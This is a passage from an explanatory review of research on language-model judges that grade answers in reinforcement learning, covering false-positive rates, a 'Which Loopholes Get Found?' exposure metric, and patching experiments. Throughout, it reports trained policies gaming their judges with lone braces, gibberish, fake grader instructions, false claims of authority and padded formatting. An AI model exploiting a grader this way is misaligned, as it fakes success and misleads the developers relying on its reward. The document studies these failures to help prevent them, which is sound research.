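A test using only the ten responses from 2025 could easily have missed this, because the symbol is not among them. The only response used in both tests is an opener, which Qwen3.6 accepted on only 3.2% of problems. Qwen2.5-72B had accepted it on 87.8% of MATH problems. Apparently, a judge can lose its best-known weakness and still have another that is just as severe.

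For the same reason, the good result for Qwen3.8 covers less than it seems to. A response that the judge never accepts across 471 problems could still have a false-positive rate of about 0.6%, which is small. Responses outside the audit are more uncertain, because the rate for one response can differ by up to 67 percentage points from the average for its type. Two models from one developer are also too few to show whether newer judges are safer in general.

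Model size does not predict the false-positive rate here either. The smallest xVerify model, with half a billion parameters, accepted each contentless answer on at most 0.4% of the problems, a far lower rate than that of Qwen3.6, which has 70 times as many parameters. The damage a flaw like Qwen3.6's would do in training also depends on how often the policy produces that symbol.

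## When a more accurate judge trains a worse model

Zhao and colleagues' training run collapsed because its judge had a glaring flaw. But *From Accuracy to Robustness* reports that a judge can also become more accurate on an ordinary verification set and still train a worse model. Gupta and Joshi cite this study, led by Huang, for the error rates of rule-based verifiers. It first tests graders on fixed answers, then uses some of them to supply rewards in training.

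### Correct answers that rules reject

The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of four math training datasets: MATH, DeepscaleR, ORZ-Math and Skywork-OR1. Four models together produced 8,000 answers, two per question, and GPT-4o labelled each one by comparing it with the reference answer. Three rule-based verifiers then graded the answers from the strongest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

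When the rules accepted an answer, they were right at least about 99% of the time on every collection. Their recall was lower. The 86% average given in the paper is for the simplest verifier, which mostly compares strings. The other two can parse mathematical notation, and they averaged 92% and 93%. One of these, Hugging Face's Math-Verify, supplied the rules in the training experiments.

The reference answer to one question is π/4. The model answered 45°, which is the same angle, and the rules rejected it. Another question is about the number of points where the diagonals of an n-sided polygon intersect. The reference answer is the binomial coefficient C(n, 4), and the rules rejected the equivalent expression n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) / 24.

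The rules rejected correct answers most often on Skywork-OR1, where recall was between 78% and 88%. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models. The paper's explanation is that strong models solve harder questions, whose answers are more complicated and can be written in more forms. If that is right, rules become a worse source of reward as the model being trained improves.

### Rechecking only the rejections

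Almost everything the rules accept is correct, so only their rejections need a second look. The researchers built a hybrid grader in which the rules go first and a language model judges only the answers they reject. If the rules have recall R₁ and the judge accepts a share R₂ of the correct answers that the rules reject, the hybrid's recall is

R₁ + (1 − R₁)R₂.

On DeepscaleR, the rules had a recall of 93.5%. A small judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, accepted half of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, which raised recall to 96.8%.

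The paper's main table of judge scores covers only the rejected answers, so its numbers are much lower than the hybrid's overall scores. The small judge averages 49% recall and 68% precision in that table, while the hybrid averaged about 96% recall and 98% precision over all the answers. The rejected answers are hard to judge, and the scores of a coin-flipping baseline suggest that a little under a fifth of them were correct.

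The hybrid's false-positive rate follows the same formula as its recall. The rules accept very few wrong answers, so nearly all of the hybrid's false positives come from the judge. The rules give no protection against contentless answers, because when they reject an empty response, the hybrid sends it to the judge.

### Fine-tuning the judge

The researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on DeepscaleR with GRPO. Before training, the model averaged 41.0 on six mathematics benchmarks. It reached 55.0 with rules alone as the reward and 57.3 with the hybrid. The hybrid increased training time by about a quarter, but training longer with rules alone did not close the gap.

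The researchers then tried to improve the small judge by fine-tuning it on its own verdicts. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answered 1,000 DeepscaleR questions eight times each, and the judge graded the answers. The researchers kept the verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's and removed duplicates, which left about 20,000 examples for fine-tuning. On the rejected answers in the static test, average recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and precision from 0.68 to 0.73. These figures imply that the judge accepted roughly 5% of wrong answers both before and after fine-tuning. Its J (recall minus the false-positive rate) therefore rose from about 0.44 to 0.57, and the fine-tuned judge should have been the better source of reward.

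The policy trained with it reached only 55.6. The table compares four graders. Its static scores measure the whole hybrid on DeepscaleR answers. General-verifier is a specialised judge from another group.

| Source of reward | Precision | Recall | Trained model's best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 99.5% | 93.5% | 55.0 |
| Rules and untrained judge | 98.6% | 96.8% | 57.3 |
| Rules and fine-tuned judge | 98.3% | 97.3% | 55.6 |
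| Rules and general-verifier | 99.4% | 98.7% | 57.0 |

Over all the DeepscaleR answers, fine-tuning raised recall by only half a point and slightly lowered precision; there was little room to improve. The gain looks large when measured on the rejected answers alone. Training with general-verifier, the most accurate judge in the table, produced a good model, so accuracy was not harmful in itself.

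At each checkpoint of the training run, the researchers had GPT-4o grade the policy's responses to 1,000 training questions as an independent check. The fine-tuned judge's reward matched GPT-4o's scores for about 450 iterations. Then the reward jumped, while GPT-4o's scores fell steeply and accuracy on the benchmarks collapsed. The 55.6 comes from the run's best checkpoint, so it doesn't reflect the collapse.

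The policy had learnt to answer with a single symbol or a long string of random characters. In one example, the question was the sum 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30 and the reference answer was 0.3. The policy answered "{". In its written reasoning, the judge described this as the set {0.3}, equated a set containing one number with the number itself, and accepted the answer.

The same thing happened when a model was trained on WebInstruct-Verified, whose questions cover general science, and tested on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions.

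| Training data | Rules alone | Rules and general-verifier | Rules and fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

The reward diverged from GPT-4o's check at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and about step 200 on WebInstruct-Verified. The last figure in the table is below the policy's score of 36.4 before training. Each figure appears to come from a single run, so a two-point difference between healthy runs could be chance. The divergence in all three runs with the fine-tuned judge is much stronger evidence.

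### Why this judge failed

The fine-tuning may be partly to blame. All the answers in its data were real attempts by one strong model, so the judge had no practice at rejecting an answer that was only a brace. Across 13 types of worthless answer, such as symbols, gibberish and bare claims to be correct, the untrained judge accepted 12.3% on average and the fine-tuned judge accepted 18.8%.

However, the two judges also had different prompts. In the static tests, the untrained judge saw only the reference and the candidate, and its prompt included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers such as random strings. The fine-tuned judge also saw the question, and its prompt lacked that instruction. Zhao and colleagues found that including the question greatly increased acceptance of answers with no content in mathematics. If the training runs used the same prompts, as the published examples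 suggest for the fine-tuned judge, the prompt may explain part of the failure. It can't explain all of it, because general-verifier also saw the question and its training runs didn't fail.

The untrained judge also accepted 23.6% of single-symbol answers, compared with 29.5% for the fine-tuned judge, yet no policy exploited this flaw. The researchers suggest that their policies were too weak to do so. That is hard to believe, since writing a brace takes no skill and the same base model learnt to do it when trained with the fine-tuned judge. Chance may have played a part, because a policy has to produce an exploit before training can reinforce it.

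### A judge that gives only a verdict

The xVerify models, which output a verdict with no reasoning, were the most robust judges in the test of worthless answers. The 3-billion-parameter version accepted 0.4% of these answers on average. The researchers call it discriminative and also used it in the hybrid for a training run on DeepscaleR. In the published checkpoints, which go up to step 550, the run's reward never exceeded GPT-4o's by more than 0.004.

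The trained model scored 21.7% on the 2024 AIME competition, compared with 15.3% to 20.4% for the best checkpoints of the other DeepscaleR runs. This is a good sign but weak evidence for ranking the judges, because the paper gives no six-benchmark average for this run, and the AIME score fell from 18.6% to 16.2% between steps 300 and 400 before it recovered.

The paper offers two explanations for the difference. First, a judge's written reasoning can mislead it, as in the case of the brace. Second, training on a simple choice between correct and incorrect may teach a model to ignore irrelevant features of the text, while a model that learns to write whole explanations may learn more accidental associations.

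The first explanation fits the example, but short output alone does not protect a judge. Llama 3 8B accepted most of Zhao and colleagues' contentless answers even when it could output only one word. Written reasoning is not always a weakness either. Qwen2.5-72B wrote out its reasoning and accepted only 1.2% of the worthless answers in this study. xVerify's varied training data is another likely reason for its success. An experiment that fine-tuned the same model on the same answers, with and without written reasoning, would separate the two causes.

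The paper recommends using rules where they have high precision and high recall, adding a judge where the rules reject too many correct answers, and preferring a discriminative judge for that role. The first two recommendations have good support, but the third is based on only one family of judges and one training run.

### When better scores do predict better training

The VerifyBench paper seems to report the opposite result. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on DeepMath-103K, a large set of mathematics problems, with five graders, and tested the trained models on three mathematics benchmarks. The table gives each grader's accuracy on VerifyBench and the J calculated from it.

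| Grader | Accuracy on VerifyBench | J |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.95% | 0.22 |
| Math-Verify (rules) | 66.95% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.10% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.00% | 0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.80% | 0.90 |

The two best judges clearly improved the policy, while weak ones could make it worse. Yan and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is useful for choosing a judge.

These five graders differ by 34 points of accuracy, while the untrained and fine-tuned judges in *From Accuracy to Robustness* differed by half a point of recall after the rules were applied. A static test can easily show that a judge with a J of 0.22 is a bad choice, but can still provide little evidence about which of two good judges will stay reliable during training. The VerifyBench experiment also can't rule out exploitation, and the paper lists the failure to identify reward hacking among its limitations.

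Math-Verify's overall score probably understates how well it grades a purely mathematical training set, since it was right about 85.60% of the numerical answers.

### Errors that are random

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive what should happen if a judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. Let p be the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer to a question. In a simplified model of GRPO, p changes at the rate

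dp/dt = −η (J / σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is a constant for the size of the training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out, and a lower J only makes this slower. With a J of 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect judge. If J is zero nothing changes on average, and if it is negative the wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python programs with artificial errors in the reward, and its accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J, as the equation predicts.

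All the graders in the VerifyBench experiment had a positive J on the benchmark. If some of them did make the policy worse, either their errors were not random in this sense or their J was much lower on the policy's own answers.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much random error training can tolerate. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs, with a reward equal to the share of three tests that a program passed. Running the tests gives a reliable result, so the researchers could corrupt the reward during training and still measure true performance afterwards. In the main experiment, the model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and with probability p they reversed every test result for all 16.

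Without errors, the average score late in training was 0.890. With error rates of up to 20% it stayed within one point of that, and at 30% it was two points lower. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. Larger error rates clearly lowered the best score reached in training, by eight points at 40% and thirty points at 50%.

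The arithmetic explains why so much error did so little harm. Reversing a group turns each reward r into 1 − r, which changes the sign of every advantage A and leaves its size alone. The average advantage is therefore

(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A.

At an error rate of 20%, the average signal is 60% of its full strength and still points the right way. The factor 1 − 2p is also J, since the reward is wrong equally often for passes and failures. (A small penalty for badly formatted programs stayed in place throughout, so some learning was possible even at 50%.)

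Reversing a whole group is a mild kind of error, however, because it only inverts the order of the answers. A real judge grades each answer separately. When the researchers reversed the results of individual programs at a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 without errors. Only two runs used individual reversals, but the other policy model, GLM4-9B, showed a similar pattern.

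More importantly, the researchers drew new errors each time a problem came up, so a wrong program that earned a reward once would usually earn none the next time. The paper states that these experiments do not model persistent blind spots, and the fine-tuned judge's tendency to favor a brace was one of those.

### A numerical example

Suppose a policy gives three kinds of response. At the start, 30% are correct, almost 70% are ordinary wrong answers, and one in 10,000 is a bare brace. Two judges could supply the reward:

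| | Accepts correct answers | Accepts ordinary wrong answers | Accepts a brace | Accuracy on a balanced set of ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with random errors | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Judge with a blind spot | 90% | 5% | 100% | 92.5% |

The second judge is much better on the verification set, because a set of 2,000 sampled answers would probably contain no braces.

A simplified version of training multiplies the probability of each response by 2ᵃ in every round, where a is the fraction of the time that the judge accepts the response, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. Each round doubles the probability of a response that the judge always accepts relative to one that it always rejects.

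| Round | Correct answers, judge with random errors | Correct answers, judge with a blind spot | Average reward from judge with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 0.31 |
| 5 | 77% | 89% | 0.81 |
| 10 | 96% | 99% | 0.89 |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.90 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 75% | 0.93 |
| 150 | nearly 100% | 8% | 0.99 |

The random errors only slow training. A perfect judge would bring the policy to 90% correct in 4.4 rounds, and this judge takes 7.3, which is 4.4 divided by its J of 0.6.

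At first, the judge with the blind spot trains the better model. Ordinary wrong answers soon disappear, and the policy looks excellent for dozens of rounds. But the judge accepts a brace 100% of the time and a correct answer only 90% of the time, so the ratio of braces to correct answers grows by 7% each round. Braces become more common than correct answers at about round 116. The average reward keeps rising, so someone who watched only the reward would see nothing wrong. The run with the fine-tuned judge followed a similar course, with hundreds of healthy iterations before a sudden rise in reward.

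Making the exploit rarer at the start does not help much. If only one response in a million were a brace, it would overtake the correct answers 66 rounds later. The policy must produce the exploit at least once, but training gives it many chances. In the DeepscaleR runs, the policy wrote 8,192 responses per iteration, or about 3.7 million in 450 iterations.

In this example, the policy learns to answer with a brace because the judge accepts a brace more often than it accepts correct answers. On a question the policy cannot solve, it produces no correct answers, so a brace only has to be accepted more often than ordinary wrong answers, which this judge accepts 5% of the time. A real policy uses the same parameters for every question, so a habit it learns on hard questions could spread to those it can solve.

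The theory of random errors also stops applying here. In Rad and colleagues' model, all wrong answers have the same chance of being accepted, and the model predicts that the remaining wrong answers become more evenly spread during training. In Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run, nearly all responses were the same phrase. A policy settling on one kind of wrong answer is a sign that the judge treats that kind differently.

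### Errors that repeat

An answer that exploits a judge does not have to be empty. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on factual questions with GPT-4o as the judge. They warn that weaker judges may accept wrong answers if they are very long, which leads to reward hacking. A policy can lengthen its answer to any question.

Rules also make repeated errors, but mostly by rejecting correct answers. If they accept π/4 and reject 45°, the policy can learn to write angles in radians, which does no harm. If they reject every form in which the policy writes the answer, the policy learns nothing from that question, however long it trains. This may be why the gap between the rules and the hybrid persisted on DeepscaleR, since random errors should only have slowed training.

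Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with real judges, which predicted from the code whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With Qwen3-4B as the judge, it peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the passes, but Qwen3-4B had lower precision. The policy seems to have exploited Qwen3-4B, although there was only one run per judge and the paper does not identify what the policy exploited.

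Qwen3-4B was also one of the two judges that worked well in the VerifyBench experiment. There it only had to compare each answer with a reference answer, whereas here it had to work out what a program would do without running it. Its 92% on VerifyBench therefore did not predict its performance on the second task.

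## Predicting which of a judge's errors training will exploit

A policy that exploits its judge usually settles on only one or two of the judge's flaws. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that an error's harm depends less on how often the judge makes it than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. They add that no study had directly measured how often a policy produces answers that exploit its judge during reinforcement learning. *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, from November 2026, combines the judge's errors and the policy's tendencies in one number that developers can calculate before training.

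### Exposure

Training can only reinforce a wrong answer if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. Suppose the policy writes N responses per training step, produces a certain kind of wrong answer with probability p, and has a judge that accepts this kind with probability F. Then the exposure of that flaw is

exposure = N × p × F,

which is the average number of times per step that the judge rewards this kind of answer.

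Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per step, and 4% of them are a lone brace. The fine-tuned judge that failed in *From Accuracy to Robustness* accepts a brace 63% of the time, so it would reward about 6.5 braces per step, or nearly 2,000 in 300 steps. A judge that accepts a brace 0.4% of the time would reward about 0.04 per step, or about 12 in 300 steps. A lenient judge also rewards few braces if the policy rarely writes them. If only one response in 4,000 were a brace, the fine-tuned judge would also reward about 0.04 per step.

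### Making rare answers common enough to study

The study covers 14 kinds of response, including lone symbols, random characters, opening phrases with no solution, bare claims to be correct and fake instructions to the grader. Thirteen of them come from *From Accuracy to Robustness*. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, naturally produces these in only 19 of 174,760 responses. At that rate, a judge that accepted every one would give them only 0.03 rewards per step.

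The researchers therefore raised the rates by fine-tuning, which they call seeding. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) had done something similar in *Countdown-Code*, where they fine-tuned models on a stronger model's solutions, 1.2% of which cheated by tampering with the tests. The fine-tuned models hardly cheated at first, but with reinforcement learning, cheating peaked at 80 to 90% of attempts in two of them.

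For the seeding, the researchers took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers and replaced some with examples of the 14 kinds. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the set. The researchers made three versions of the policy and rotated the shares so that every kind had each share once. This arrangement, a Latin square, separates how often the policy writes each kind from how lenient the judge is towards it. For example, a given judge is equally lenient towards a brace in all three versions, but the policy writes braces at three different rates.

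Before training, the researchers sampled 4,000 responses from each policy on each set of problems to measure p. They measured F by giving each judge the 14 kinds of answer on 471 problems, with the prompt it would have in training. They then recorded the exposure scores.

The 36 main runs each lasted 300 steps. At each step, the policy wrote eight responses to each of 32 problems, and the judge was the only source of reward. Twenty-four runs combined four judges, three policies and two sets of problems, one hard and one easy. Another nine tested whether the results carried over to three more judges, using only hard problems. The last three used a policy with no seeding. The researchers counted a flaw as exploited when the share of the policy's test responses that were wrong in that way and accepted by the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two checks in a row.

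### What the policies exploited first

The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure.

| Score used for prediction | Correctly named the first flaw exploited | AUROC in the 24 core runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Frequency in the policy's responses | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
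| Judge's static accuracy | Cannot name a flaw | 0.379 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen exploited flaw above a randomly chosen unexploited one, with ties counted as half. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and a random score has 0.5. The 24 core runs had 14 possible flaws each, or 336 in total, and the policies exploited nine. Exposure misordered 2.6% of the pairs of one exploited and one unexploited flaw, and the false-positive rate misordered 6.3%.

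The two scores look close because most of these comparisons are easy. Six of the runs used xVerify, which accepted each of the 14 kinds on at most 0.4% of the problems, so any score that includes the false-positive rate will rank the 84 flaws in those runs near the bottom. Predicting which flaw a run exploits first is harder, and exposure was right twice as often. In five of the 12 runs, the first flaw exploited had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency.

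Static accuracy was a poor predictor of exploitation. Its AUROC tests whether policies exploit less accurate judges more, and a value below 0.5 means that the opposite was somewhat more common. This is not evidence that higher accuracy makes a judge easier to exploit, because there were only four judges, and the most accurate, xVerify, was the only one that no policy exploited.

The 12 runs are not fully independent, because they started from only three policies. Six further runs used new starting policies, each seeded with only two kinds of answer, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The researchers chose the pairs so that exposure would disagree with one of its two factors. In one run the pair was a false claim of authority and an explanation that only asserts the answer is correct:

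| | Claim of authority | Empty explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the policy's responses | 2.13% | 0.59% |
| Judge accepts | 61% | 90% |
| Exposure | 3.33 | 1.35 |

The policy exploited the claim of authority first, although the judge was more lenient towards the empty explanation. Exposure predicted correctly in all six runs, while the false-positive rate was wrong in four and frequency was wrong in two. The researchers had picked cases where the scores disagreed, so these figures do not show how often either of the latter two would be wrong in general.

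Exposure also roughly predicts when exploitation will start. In the main runs, the starting step was about 280 divided by the exposure. For the run above, this formula predicts about step 82, with a 90% range from 44 to 153, and the policy started exploiting the flaw at step 60. In all six runs, exploitation started within the predicted range but early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step. The ranges are so wide that even a consistent error of that size falls within them.

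### The more accurate judge again

Two of the four core judges were the fine-tuned judge from *From Accuracy to Robustness* and its base model. On the policy's own answers, the fine-tuned judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.979 and the base model had 0.933. Yet on hard problems, the policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the base model in only one of three. Each pair of runs began with the same policy, so the starting policy cannot explain the difference.

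The fine-tuned judge accepted a brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for its base model. This helps explain why the policy in the earlier study exploited only the fine-tuned judge, even though the two judges seemed about equally lenient towards single symbols. The earlier rates were averages over many symbols, and the policy needed only one that worked. Fine-tuning may not be the whole cause, because the two judges again had different prompts.

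### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

The policy exploited flaws only on hard problems. The original policy had solved these once or twice in eight attempts, and the easy problems five to seven times. Twelve pairs of core runs differed only in the set of problems, and in seven of them the policy exploited a flaw on the hard problems but not on the easy ones. Some flaws did not spread on easy problems even with exposures of up to 9.4.

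GRPO's advantage formula explains most of this. If the judge accepts a share q of a group, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(q(1 − q)). An accepted response is 1 − q above the mean, so dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of √((1 − q) / q), as Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. The software in this study estimates the standard deviation by dividing by seven instead of eight, which changes the advantage slightly, to

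√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

If the judge accepts one response in a group of eight, that response has an advantage of 2.47, compared with 0.35 for each accepted response when it accepts seven. A reward therefore has the most effect when the rest of the group has failed, which happens often on hard problems.

In the first ten steps, the judges with exploitable flaws accepted 19% to 23% of all responses on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. The researchers point out that an accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. This is only part of the explanation, because rejections also affect training. A rejected response has an advantage of −√(7q / (8(1 − q))), so the penalty is heavier when most of the group succeeds. The table applies both formulas to a flaw that the judge accepts 63% of the time.

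| | Hard problems | Easy problems |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all responses accepted | 21% | 64% |
| Advantage when the judge accepts the exploit | +1.81 | +0.70 |
| Advantage when the judge rejects it | −0.48 | −1.25 |
| Average advantage | +0.96 | −0.02 |

An exploit spreads only if F is greater than q. On hard problems the exploit scores much better than the policy's usual responses, but on easy problems it scores no better, so training doesn't favour it there, however often the policy writes it.

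The researchers tested a score that takes this into account:

p(F − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

It raised the AUROC in the core runs from 0.974 to 0.993, mainly by giving lower scores to flaws on easy problems. It was a secondary analysis and identified the same 12 first flaws as exposure did.

Even on easy problems, a flaw that the judge accepts 90% of the time would have an average advantage of about +0.51 (right-hand column), so it might spread in a longer run. The hard and easy sets drew on their two source collections in different proportions. The researchers checked that the gap in advantage remains within one source, but they did not train on problems from a single source.

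Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation. An accepted response would then have an advantage of 1 − q, or about 0.79 on hard problems and 0.36 on easy ones. This reduces the difference without removing it. However, in a simulated training run by Bay and Yearick, success on the hardest problems stalled without the division and improved with it.

### Patching one flaw

A developer who finds a flaw before training can add a rule that rejects answers exploiting it. The researchers tried this by repeating four of the core runs with one kind of answer blocked. They chose runs in which they would predict that training would exploit a different flaw after the patch depending on whether they used exposure or the false-positive rate, and they recorded both predictions before the repeat runs.

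In two of the runs, they blocked the answer that the judge accepted most often. This did not change which flaw the policy exploited first, because the policy had been exploiting a different one. In the other two, they blocked the flaw the policy had originally exploited, and the policy moved on to another. These patches delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps.

Exposure correctly predicted which error the policy would exploit in three of the four runs, and the false-positive rate did so in none. In the fourth run, exposure ranked first a fake system message that the policy wrote often. The judge accepted this message only 30% of the time, when it already accepted 26% of all the policy's responses, so the message had little advantage and did not spread. The policy instead exploited the claim of authority, which ranked third by exposure. The score that subtracts q correctly ranked the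 system message lower, but its prediction was also wrong because it ranked the empty explanation first.

These runs suggest that after an audit like the "One Token" study, developers should first block the answer with the highest exposure rather than the most accepted one, and recalculate the ranking after every patch. But there were only four runs, and each reused the policy, judge and random seed of an earlier run.

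### Later takeovers

Exposure uses the policy as it is before training, so it predicts only the first flaw that the policy exploits. In six of the main, patched and two-flaw runs, the policy later exploited another flaw. In a second run with the claim of authority and the empty explanation, the policy exploited the claim from step 50 and the empty explanation from step 70, and by the end the empty explanation had replaced the claim. The empty explanation's exposure before training was only 0.89, less than half that of any flaw that a policy exploited in the main runs.

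At the start of such a run, the judge accepts about a fifth of all responses, so both exploits score above average, and the more frequent one is rewarded more often. Once claims of authority fill most of each group, the judge accepts about 61% of the group. A claim of authority then scores only average, while an empty explanation, which the judge accepts 90% of the time, scores well above average. In all six runs where a second exploit later took over, the judge accepted it more often than the first.

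The second exploit can also take over only if the policy keeps producing it for long enough. In the other run with the same pair of flaws, the empty explanation disappeared from the policy's responses too early to take over, and the claim of authority remained dominant. Exposure scores measured before training did not predict this difference, because the empty explanation had the higher exposure (1.35, against 0.89) in the run where it disappeared. A developer could detect a takeover in progress by measuring exposure again on the current policy.

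### From seeded flaws to natural ones

These results come from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps on math problems with integer answers. Larger policies might find exploits outside the 14 kinds. The seeding was also heavy, replacing about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs. The two-flaw runs are more realistic because their share of bad examples is closer to the 1.2% that Khalifa and colleagues found in data from a real model.

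More seeding seemed to lead to more exploitation. In the core runs, policies exploited none of the 112 flaws at the 0.3% seeding level, two at 1.2% and seven at 4.0%. The researchers' test of this trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), partly because all nine cases involved the same four kinds of answer.

None of the three control runs without seeding led to exploitation, but each produced only 76,800 responses, of which about eight would be expected to be of the 14 kinds. The DeepscaleR run that collapsed in *From Accuracy to Robustness* had first produced about 3.7 million responses. At the same natural rate, about 400 of them would have been of these kinds. That estimate is rough because the run used a different policy, but it shows why the controls are weak evidence that longer runs are safe.

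Runs with more responses per step also need a more sensitive audit. If a kind of answer never appears in 4,000 samples, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.075%. At 256 responses per step, that rate gives an exposure of at most 0.19 rewards per step, which is too low to matter in 300 steps. At 8,192 responses per step, as in the DeepscaleR run, it gives about six. All the runs in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* used 256 responses per step, so they don't show whether six rewards would have the same effect in a batch 32 times as large.

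Estimating very low rates without millions of samples is difficult. The research group EleutherAI tried to estimate how often a model would cheat on programming problems. It started the model's reasoning with text that leads towards an exploit, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was three in a billion, but the measured rate was about three in 10,000. The method missed most early exploits because they came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce a cheating program. The trend in the estimates did predict which exploits would become common, but this was an easy test because it mostly involved distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data.

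The training method also affects the timing. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs in which small models could cheat on programming problems. Models that cheated more often before training did not always take less time to reach the point where half their responses were cheating. The order of the problems, the number of responses per problem and the learning rate also affected when they reached it. Models reached that point earlier when training started with easy problems than with many other orders, possibly because the hard problems then came together at the end, where few correct answers competed with the exploit. This fits the finding about hard problems. Because these settings affect the timing, the formula for when exploitation starts, which comes from runs with identical settings, may not hold for runs with different ones.

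Exposure may also miss flaws that correct answers can trigger. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal sums with a checker that accepted any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly correct solutions, and accuracy leveled off below its normal level. When the word was "python", the model wrote code, invented its output, and got almost no answers right. A trigger that was rare at first could still become common if responses containing it tended to be correct, because training rewarded them for being correct. None of the 14 kinds in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* contains a solution, so its experiments could not show this effect.

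Training outcomes also vary by chance, even with identical settings. Gupta and Joshi cite a study led by Li in which a policy collapsed with five of ten random seeds, mostly into empty responses.

An audit can only measure the flaws on its list. Jinyan Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, describes an exploit that nobody had seeded or looked for. It appeared in one of 16 training runs, at about step 400. GPT-4o was grading the answers of the policy, Qwen3-4B, to factual questions against a reference. The policy began writing longer answers with headings, bullet points and sections titled "Key context". On 150 questions from outside its training data, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the final policy's answers, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer.

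Su then had GPT-4o add similar formatting to answers from the other models without changing their content, and the share that the judge accepted rose by 7 to 13 percentage points. These answers would pass any check for empty responses. A developer could look for such flaws by sampling the policy's own wrong answers and checking what the accepted ones have in common. Su replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one and has not seen the problem again, but only one of the 16 runs before the change had failed, so this may be partly luck.
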